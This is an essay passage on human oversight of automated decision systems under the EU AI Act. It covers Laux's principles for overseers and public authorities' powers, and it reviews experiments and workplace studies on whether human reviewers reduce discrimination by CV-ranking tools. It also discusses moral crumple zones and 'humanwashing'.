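In 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Johann Laux took up Green's call for justification backed by evidence and added a theory of how to organise the overseers. Laux drew on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections, courts and fixed terms of office all limit the damage such officials can do. Laux calls the same approach to AI oversight "institutionalised distrust".

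Laux separates overseers by when they can affect a decision. A first-degree overseer, such as the recruiter who reads the ranking and chooses whom to invite, has "counterfactual influence", meaning that their involvement could have changed the initial decision. A second-degree overseer comes in after the decision and can only correct it or the system. Examples are an auditor who examines the tool's logs, an official who hears an appeal, and Meta's Oversight Board, which can restore posts the company has removed from Facebook.

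Overseers inside and outside the employer may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A recruiter may not understand the hiring tool and may want to finish for the day. An auditor may know statistics but little about hiring, and may be lenient with a software company in the hope of another contract. Moving oversight outside the employer therefore removes one conflict of interest but can create another. Laux proposes six principles to address these problems.

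| Principle | What it could mean for outside oversight of the CV-ranking tool |
| --- | --- |
| Justification | Auditors show by tests that they can find the tool's errors |
| Periodical mandates | The software company must change its auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | A panel with varied experience judges whether the tool discriminates |
| Limited powers | No single body sets the rules, performs the audit and hears the appeal |
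| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can challenge poor oversight before an authority or a court |
| Transparency | The auditor publishes its methods and results in terms that applicants can follow |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who has to leave after three years takes their knowledge of the tool with them, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but Laux doubts that two are enough for their differing judgments to improve a decision, and would add a third.

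Laux judges that the principles do more to improve overseers' incentives than their competence. Rotation, panels and appeals make it harder for a self-interested auditor to do harm, but they do not improve anyone's understanding of how the tool works. Laux also warns that evidence on fairness can give a false impression of certainty. Researchers can count injuries in an experiment without much dispute, but before they can measure whether overseers protect applicants from discrimination, people must agree on what a fair shortlist looks like.

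### What affected people and their representatives can see

Applicants know things that neither organisation has recorded. An applicant may know that the tool missed her nursing qualification, or that a gap in her CV was due to medical treatment. The employer is unlikely to discover these mistakes on its own, because it sees how well the people it hired perform but never finds out how well the people it rejected would have performed.

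A rejected applicant knows her own result but not the ranking or who else applied, so she can't see much of the pattern in a hiring tool's decisions. An organisation that hears from many applicants can compare them. If three people with degrees from the same country complain to an equality body about three different employers that all use the same tool, the body has reason to suspect the tool, even though each employer has only one unhappy applicant. The equality body also knows discrimination law and has no product to sell or vacancy to fill.

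Workers' representatives can see how working conditions affect decisions. They may hear from several recruiters that nobody has time to open the low-ranked CVs, or that a manager objects to overrides, and they can raise the problem without exposing any one recruiter. The EU's Platform Work Directive already involves them in regular evaluations of the automated systems that manage platform workers. But they represent people who have jobs, and applicants seldom have an organisation to represent them. A works council may care more about how the tool treats current staff than how it treats applicants.

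People who take part in oversight also need real authority over the decision. Without it, Green concludes, agencies and companies will often ignore public concerns. While the European Commission was drafting the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for certain uses to be banned. According to Green, the proposal banned a few uses but permitted most of those the coalition had singled out, labelling them high-risk. Some US cities did ban police facial recognition after sustained local campaigns. If applicants could comment on the ranking tool but not stop or change it, the employer would learn about their concerns but have little reason to act on them.

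### The powers of public authorities under the AI Act

Market surveillance authorities have the strongest outside powers in the Act. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 74 entitles them to full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, so far as their tasks require it. They can ask for remote access through a technical interface. According to the online guide *Article 74*, they can also obtain the source code, but only if it is necessary for assessing whether the system complies and if testing or auditing based on the provider's data and documentation has been exhausted or proved insufficient.

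If a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order its withdrawal from the market under Article 79, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains. No recruiter or single employer could do that. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority. This right is separate from the right to an explanation that Article 86 gives some affected persons.

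The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both the model and the system, with some exceptions. If a large AI developer built a CV-ranking tool on its own model and sold it, the AI Office would normally supervise the tool, while the national authority would still supervise an unrelated employer that used it. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them.

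Article 77 covers authorities, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Under its original wording, which the European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows, they could request any documentation the Act required for high-risk systems under Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendments route these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay. But the new wording is wider in some ways. It covers "any information or documentation", no longer mentions Annex III, and obliges the authorities to help one another. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

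If the documents do not establish whether discrimination has occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing and must be closely involved in it. For the CV-ranking tool, the testers could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex or the country of a degree. This would combine the equality body's knowledge of discrimination with the authority's access to the system, since neither body has both.

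### How far the authorities existed in 2026

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had national contact points for eight of the 27 states. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, nine states had designated both their market surveillance authority and their notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess products, as of 17 June 2026. Twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had none of these.

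All 27 states had named their Article 77 bodies. Belgium had 20 on the Commission's list and Austria had 19, but neither country had a market surveillance authority. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body in either country would have nowhere to send its request until the government appointed such an authority.

The number of bodies is also a poor guide to how well a country can detect discrimination. By May 2025, 25 states had named 210 authorities. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, called that total staggering and asked whether it reflected reality. Hungary has named only its data protection authority. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act*, Ireland's nine include its human rights and equality commission, but also its environmental protection agency and the ombudsman for the defence forces.

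A country can designate an authority without giving it enough qualified staff. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources but sets no minimum number of staff. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the Commission should give the AI Office "a sufficient number" of permanent expert staff, again without a figure. A country could therefore formally comply by adding the Act to the duties of an equality body where nobody can understand a test report.

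These bodies will also have little to inspect for some time. Ireland's nine were due to gain their new powers on 2 August 2026, but providers of hiring tools need not produce the Act's technical documentation until December 2027. The European Union gave the late appointment of national authorities as one reason for postponing those duties. The campaign group ECNL, in *AI Omnibus*, opposed the delay and expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. Since a tool already on the market can stay there unchanged, some of those systems might never come under the high-risk rules.

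### Cost, delay, trade secrets and distance

Outside oversight costs money, and a small employer could not pay for a laboratory experiment with forty recruiters. Employers could share the cost if the law required one test per tool instead of one per employer. If an experiment cost €90,000 and 300 employers used the tool, each would pay €300. A shared test can't show how recruiters behave in a particular office, so each employer would still have to record its own overrides and shortlisting rates. The AI Office may also reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement from operators that have broken the rules, so that those who caused the expense pay for it.

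Prior approval also takes time, during which the employer keeps hiring in the old way. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can be more accurate, fair and consistent than public servants, so delaying a good tool could leave some people worse off. A fixed deadline for the reviewer would limit this harm. In a related situation, the Omnibus gives the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. Updates are a harder problem, because a software company may change its model several times a year. Requiring approval for every version would discourage improvements, but an approval of only the first version would soon be out of date. A sensible rule would require a new review after significant changes and rely on monitoring for smaller ones.

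Companies may object, as SCHUFA did, that they would have to reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to control access rather than refuse it. Authorities that obtain documents under Articles 74 and 77 must keep them confidential, and the paired-CV test needs no source code. Trade secrecy conflicts more with Green's public review, which depends on open code and training data. A workable compromise is to let the regulator inspect the code in private and make the provider publish error rates, selection rates for different groups and the results of tests with recruiters. Applicants would then learn how well the tool performs, but not exactly how it works.

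The most serious objection to outside oversight is its distance from individual cases. A regulator that finds a bias after six months cannot give the woman who ran her family's shop the interview she missed, and it never read her CV. Outside bodies can answer that, instead of reviewing each case themselves, they can check whether the people inside do so properly, by examining the recruiter's workload, the override records and the results of planted errors. This works well for non-discrimination, where the evidence often lies in patterns across many applicants. It works less well for accountability, because an equality body that did not choose the tool, set the workload or reject the applicant cannot fairly answer for the decision. It can still force the employer and the software company to answer, provided that someone inside had the duty to consider her application and recorded the reasons.

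## Whether human overseers reduce discrimination

Non-discrimination justifies human oversight only if overseers notice unjustified treatment and correct it without adding unfairness of their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

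Research on whether human overseers reduce discrimination has drawn on hiring and banking staff, members of the public, and workplace records. In two large experiments, reviewers let a system's bias influence their decisions. In two workplaces, people produced fairer results than the system would have alone.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested hiring and lending professionals in a three-stage experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

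In the first stage, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which stood in for doing a job. They also decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points and they turned these into 300, which stood in for repaying a loan. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 points.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers had first tried a statistical correction, but it could not protect against both kinds of bias at once, so they left gender and nationality out of the fair version.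 That version could still be indirectly biased, because income, for example, can differ between men and women.

In the third stage, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. They earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more of the loan. Those with a system saw an overall grade, and plus and minus signs showing how it rated each characteristic. The researchers told them which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

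Before choosing, the professionals said which characteristics mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant and only 10% called nationality irrelevant, although 71% said their company had a diversity policy.

They took little notice of the advice. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one and did not rate it as fairer or more accurate.

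| Result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender bias | Against men | None found | Against women |
| Nationality bias | In favour of Germans | Not reduced | Against Italians |
| Hiring: sums done by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums if the professional had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
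| Lending: points if the professional had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and AI did not improve their choices. Most of them would have earned more by following either system. How much more is uncertain, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

Advice with little influence can turn a bias against men into a bias against women if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times and pick the man in 480 cases. If a system that favours men changes just 40 decisions from the woman to the man, they will pick the man in 520 cases. Hardly any recruiter would feel that the system had influenced them.

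In their conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that professionals who had said they preferred men, or Germans, were more likely to choose them. This effect was equally strong whether they used the fair system, the generic system or no system. The fair system therefore changed the average result without reducing the effect of individual prejudice.

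The paper concludes that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic system. This is true in that people using that system discriminated against women, while people without any AI did not. But an employer with a biased system would not necessarily do better to let it decide alone. The professionals followed even its strongest recommendations only slightly more often than chance, so they probably discriminated less than the system would have alone, though they also ignored its useful advice.

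The experiment also left out the overseer's main advantage, which is knowing things the system does not. The professionals saw the same few facts as the system and could not read a covering letter, ask about a gap in employment or judge an interview for themselves. The experiment is therefore a fair test only of recruiters who look at just a score and a short profile.

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals, all volunteers. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. This may explain why the warning about the generic system had so little effect. A recruiter who thinks the company only wants the best performer may treat gender as another useful predictor.

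Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but the HR manager described by Sterz and colleagues faces the same conflict, having to correct unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

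### An experiment in which people copied the AI

People in the United States followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people, recruited online, who screened CVs for 16 occupations ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men had similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. With four good candidates for three places, participants had to choose more people from one group than from the other.

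The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves to control the level of bias. Some recommendations were balanced. Others favoured one group about as strongly as real language models had in the researchers' tests, and the most extreme recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI's recommendations | Probability that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
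| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at almost the same rate as it did. They resisted only the most extreme recommendations, and then only slightly. They followed a bias towards non-white candidates as readily as one towards white candidates, so existing prejudice alone does not explain their choices.

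Thinking the AI's advice was poor did little to protect participants from its influence. Even among those who called it poor, an AI that recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs made a preference for white candidates 44.6% less likely. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading the CVs appeared to make participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes. But none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is weak support for bias training.

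In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, concluded that people accept an AI's bias unless it is obvious. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that current rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve this problem.

The participants were not necessarily recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing weaker candidates. A participant who saw the AI recommend both white men could not tell from a single round whether it was biased or whether those two had slightly better CVs. A working recruiter would have the same difficulty with one vacancy, but would have more chances to notice a pattern over a year.

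### Why people follow biased advice and reject fair advice

The professionals in Europe mostly ignored their AI, while the Americans mostly copied theirs. Differences between the experiments probably explain much of this. The Europeans had just stated their preferences, which the researchers showed them in a table. Their applicants differed in age, education and income, so the professionals had reasons of their own to choose one over the other. The Americans chose from candidates of similar quality, with little time and no warning about bias. The researchers had told them only that the study was about whether the AI agreed with people and made decisions more efficient.

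People also rely on AI selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which police officers followed a system's advice when it matched their professional intuition. A recruiter who believes that men make better warehouse managers might accept a biased ranking that puts a man first, but look for faults in a fair one that puts a woman first and reject it.

Some people follow biased advice because they feel less responsible for the result. Another study that Gaudeul and colleagues cite found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm. The study compared this to obedience to authority, in which people blame whoever gave the order. The interviewees' loyalty to their employers would strengthen this effect if they assumed the company had approved the tool.

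Other people distrust algorithms in general. They may want to keep control of the decision, or may not understand how the system reached its result. Sterz and colleagues add that people may override accurate or fair outputs because they are too confident in their own abilities. Training has had inconsistent effects on how well people oversee these systems, and so have confidence scores, which estimate how likely an output is to be correct.

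A fair system could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this argument, which comes from the economist T. A. Khan, with an employer who will hire a woman over a man only if her work would be at least two points better. If her work would rate 7 and his 6, and an accurate, unbiased AI reports these figures, the man gets the job. Without the AI, the employer has to guess, and a guess of 8 for the woman and 5 for the man would get her the job. In the experiment, preferences mattered equally with and without AI, so there was no sign of this effect. However, the professionals ignored most of the advice, so the experiment was not a strong test of what happens when prejudiced people pay close attention to an accurate system.

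The number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight, because people can override for bad reasons as well as good ones. A recruiter who never departs from the tool's ranking may have automation bias, while one who departs from it in a third of cases may be acting on prejudice. An employer can begin to distinguish good overrides from bad ones by checking which groups they help and harm, and whether the reasons given for overrides in one group would also have applied to the other.

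### Two workplaces where people reduced the gap

Some of the best evidence for human oversight comes from the decisions of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate, with the help of an algorithm that scores the risk to the child. Cheng and colleagues examined four years of these decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They found that the gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9%, but would have been 20% if the algorithm alone had decided.

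In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm could not take into account. They also knew what the caller had said, an advantage the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment lacked. But the county never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20% is an estimate of what would have happened if it had. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions, because they could have reduced it by missing Black children who were in danger or by investigating white families without good reason.

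More recent evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each one, an AI system offered a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter could check the list and then search for more people, or skip the list and only search.

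Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, counting everyone whose CV was available. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means women were selected at a lower rate than men.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone, taking its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
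| Of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates from the recruiter's own search | 0.88 |

The recruiters brought the result closer to equality at each stage. For vacancies where they checked the AI's list, its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people they contacted from that list had a ratio of 0.79. Their own searches then raised the overall ratio to 0.85, about halfway from 0.71 to equality. The results also became more equal as recruiters looked more closely at candidates, from those whose summary they saw, to those whose CV they opened, to those they contacted.

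Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender in its search results, so the recruiters could not simply count the women on their lists. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for a more varied shortlist, perhaps without realising it. Alternatively, they may have searched for skills that the system undervalued. The system had learned from candidates' responses to earlier recommendations, some of which dated from when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

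The recruiters decided when to use the AI's list, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore reflect the kind of vacancy rather than a benefit from combining people and AI. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence of human correction, because it comes from comparing the AI's and the recruiters' choices for the same vacancies. Kaya and Bogers measured whom recruiters contacted, and Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired.

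Even these recruiters favoured men in 85% of job categories. They contacted men at a higher rate than women for childcare jobs, although women had posted 63.7% of the CVs in that field. In an earlier study that Kaya and Bogers cite, human decision-makers received lists with equal numbers of men and women. This reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in those where the decision-makers had strong preferences.

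Experience can also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when using a higher-quality AI, apparently because they had stopped paying attention. The Danish recruiters did not follow this pattern, and results for the vacancies where they checked the list became more equal over the 27 months. They were also responsible for the final list and usually kept searching after seeing the AI's suggestions. A recruiter who only approves or rejects a finished ranking has less chance to find people who were left out.

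### Right and wrong overrides

An overseer can err by accepting an unfair output or by overriding a fair one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying both kinds of mistake with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, as when a radar operator decides whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft. For an overseer, the signal is an error or an unfair output.

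The theory separates two qualities in the overseer. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias, which does not mean prejudice here, is how readily the person reports a problem when the evidence is uncertain.

Suppose a CV-ranking tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are unfair. The recruiter catches 60% of the unfair ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

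- right overrides: 60% × 50 = 30
- wrong overrides: 10% × 950 = 95

The recruiter catches most of the unfair outputs, but about three in four overrides are mistakes. Fair outputs outnumber unfair ones 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many mistaken overrides.

The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of unfair outputs caught) − z(share of fair outputs wrongly flagged)

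Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and higher percentages become positive numbers. For this recruiter, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Someone guessing would flag fair and unfair outputs equally often and score 0.

The employer could respond to the 20 missed cases by telling the recruiter to be more suspicious, which changes the response bias but not the sensitivity. Or it could make the cases easier to tell apart by giving the recruiter better evidence, such as the original CV beside the tool's summary.

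| Recruiter | d′ | Unfair outputs caught | Fair outputs wrongly flagged | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.5 | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 |
| More suspicious | 1.5 | 76% | 20% | 38 | 190 |
| Better informed | 2.6 | 80% | 4% | 40 | 38 |

The more suspicious recruiter catches eight more unfair outputs but makes 95 more mistakes. A warning about automation bias could easily have this effect if it made recruiters doubt the tool without helping them see where it goes wrong. The better-informed recruiter catches more unfair outputs and makes fewer mistakes.

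*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists reasons overseers miss relevant evidence, including badly designed screens, too little time, lapses of attention and poor training. Psychologists have only recently begun to measure how well people detect discrimination in these terms. Jakob's *Detecting Gender Discrimination* describes a first step from using signal detection theory as a concept to using it to analyse data. Because this research is so new, nobody can assume that a real recruiter would do as well as the one in the example.

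Wrong overrides that affect all groups equally mainly make the shortlist worse rather than increase discrimination. But if the recruiter is quicker to doubt high scores for applicants with foreign names, most of the 95 mistakes will harm those applicants, and the oversight may cause more unfairness than the 30 right overrides remove. Interview places are usually limited, so inviting one person by mistake may mean leaving out another.

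Improving the tool makes the recruiter's overrides less reliable. If the software company reduces the number of unfair outputs from 50 to 10, the same recruiter will make 6 correct overrides and 99 wrong ones. The employer would then do better to direct the recruiter to the cases where the tool fails most often than to have them check every output for unfairness.

The calculation also shows a gap in testing reviewers with planted errors. Recruiters who know that the test contains only errors can get a perfect score by flagging everything. An employer also needs to include some correct outputs and count how many of them recruiters override.

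### Unfairness that no single file shows

The example assumed that someone already knew which 50 outputs were unfair. A careful reader can often identify a mistake such as a misread qualification from the CV, but a difference between groups may not be visible in any single file.

Imagine that 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs through the tool. It shortlists 60 women and 80 men, so the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and their ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, a common test in the United States, because the ratio is below 0.8. Raghavan and Kim note in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many computer scientists who try to make models fair refer to this rule as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law.

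A recruiter could read the files of all 140 rejected women, find a plausible reason for each rejection and never learn that the tool had selected women at three quarters of the rate for men. Each file shows a CV, a score and perhaps some reasons. One woman may have two years less experience than most people on the shortlist, and another may have a weaker degree.

The totals show the gap but not which decisions to change. Shortlisting four more women would raise their selection rate to 32% and the ratio to exactly 0.8, so the tool would pass the test. But the recruiter could choose any four, even four the tool had rightly rejected, and leave four it had wrongly rejected without an interview.

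Someone also has to decide whether the difference is unfair. Langer and colleagues emphasise that nobody can measure how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. The tool's shortlist is four women short under the four-fifths rule and 20 short under a standard of equal selection rates. If fewer of the women had a licence that the job really requires, the shortlist might be fair under a standard that compares only qualified applicants. The same decisions by the same recruiter could therefore appear to miss 20 cases, four or none, depending on the standard.

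The AI Act sets no fairness metric that would settle whether human overseers reduce discrimination, and Laux and Ruschemeier do not expect harmonised standards to answer every such question. They add that the unbiased outcome may be difficult or impossible to identify for many oversight decisions. Kaya and Bogers use the 80% threshold only as an illustration, because it comes from US practice and may not suit the EU.

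The employer should set the fairness standard in advance rather than leave it to individual recruiters. Two recruiters at the same company could choose different standards, and neither would usually have the selection rates. The employer can take legal advice and examine what the job requires before setting the standard, then have someone compare the rates regularly. A court may still disagree with the standard, but it will be able to see what the standard was and whether anyone applied it.

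### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Reviewers can also lack information about the case in front of them. Gaudeul and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of automated systems leading to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

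An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The official had no information about why an application had scored high, and so could not see that nationality had contributed to the score. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause, since the authority also demanded full repayment over small paperwork mistakes.

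The officials checked parents' files for errors but did not check the model for errors. Even if they had judged every file correctly, the result could have been discriminatory, because the model selected the files. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 Dutch parents and 5% of 1,000 non-Dutch parents have made a mistake on their forms. If the model selects 100 Dutch and 400 non-Dutch parents for checks, officials will find about 5 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 20 among the others. All 25 findings are correct, but non-Dutch parents are four times as likely to have to repay money. Because officials found more mistakes among non-Dutch parents, a model trained on these results could then wrongly predict that they make mistakes more often.

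The Dutch officials needed to know what had raised each score, but the Joint Research Centre experiment suggests that this might not have been enough. The professionals who were given the generic system knew that it used gender and nationality, yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. The Dutch officials would also have needed figures on whom the model selected, a clear instruction that nationality was not a reason for suspicion, and someone with the power to stop the model when officials reported a problem.

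## Whether overseers can fairly be held to account

The Dutch officials could not fairly be blamed for missing the role of nationality, since they had no way to see it. The same problem arises for any appointed overseer. Some have enough control over the outcome to answer for it, but others are only the nearest person to blame when a system fails.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility when those systems fail, even if they had little control over what happened. The title compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the designers and managers behind it.

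One of Elish's cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car hit Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, broadcasters were showing footage of Vasquez looking down just before the impact, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the software failures. The system had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic braking, but it did not work while Uber's software was driving.

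Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, *Arizona State Law Journal*). Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

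Vasquez shared the blame for the crash. The court heard that she had been streaming a television programme at the time, when she could have put her phone away, and Motor Authority reports that the NTSB considered her failure to watch the road the main cause. But BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that the NTSB also found that Uber's development decisions had contributed, and that the company had not dealt with "operators' automation complacency". Uber had given her the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, which is a kind of job people do badly, and only Uber could have changed the job or the software.

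Elish's criticism rests on the principle that blame should follow control. Because control comes in degrees, this principle supports dividing blame more often than excusing the operator completely. Elish finds that blame has not been divided this way in aviation. Computers now do much of the flying, but a US regulation has for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft.

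Certification can make the problem worse. Under the US standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Similarly, in hiring, a software company could show that its CV-ranking tool displays the right warnings and has a working override button, so that any error that gets through would look like the recruiter's fault.

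Operators do not always become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already found the software error. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident.

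Discrimination in hiring usually comes to light slowly, so a recruiter faces less risk of instant public blame than a safety driver does. A recruiter also has hours or days to react, unless the employer allows only sixteen seconds per CV. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability. The two can differ, as when a newspaper blames the recruiter but the law holds the employer liable.

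### Nominal overseers and the duty that stays with the organisation

A company can also use an overseer to make its system look safer before anything goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They object that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without explaining what the human does. An employer could truthfully tell applicants that a recruiter is involved in every decision even if the recruiter only clicks "confirm".

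They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is any evidence of it. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped where the people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. This is a demanding comparison, since a recruiter with a good tool could do better than a recruiter without one and still do worse than the tool alone. But the finding means an employer cannot assume that adding a person improves a decision.

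Wilson, Swana and colleagues also warn that involving a human in name only can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR, though the SCHUFA judgment has made this harder than they suggest.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) contains the strongest statement of where responsibility belongs. It describes a hypothetical lender whose AI agent proposes which accounts to freeze or send to debt collectors, while a person reviews about 300 proposals a day. The agent guesses from names which customers are women, and in the invented data it proposes action against those customers 6 percentage points more often than against others with the same repayment risk. The reviewer, who sees one account at a time, approves the freezes.

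On this view, oversight is a control measure that an organisation installs to stop a system from doing harm. Accountability is a duty that Article 5(2) of the GDPR places on the organisation, and the reviewer's approval does not transfer it. A lender that appoints a reviewer is still responsible for the freezes, just as a factory that fits a smoke alarm is still responsible for fires. The remedy is to stop the agent from using its guesses about gender, since the reviewer was never in a position to notice the pattern.

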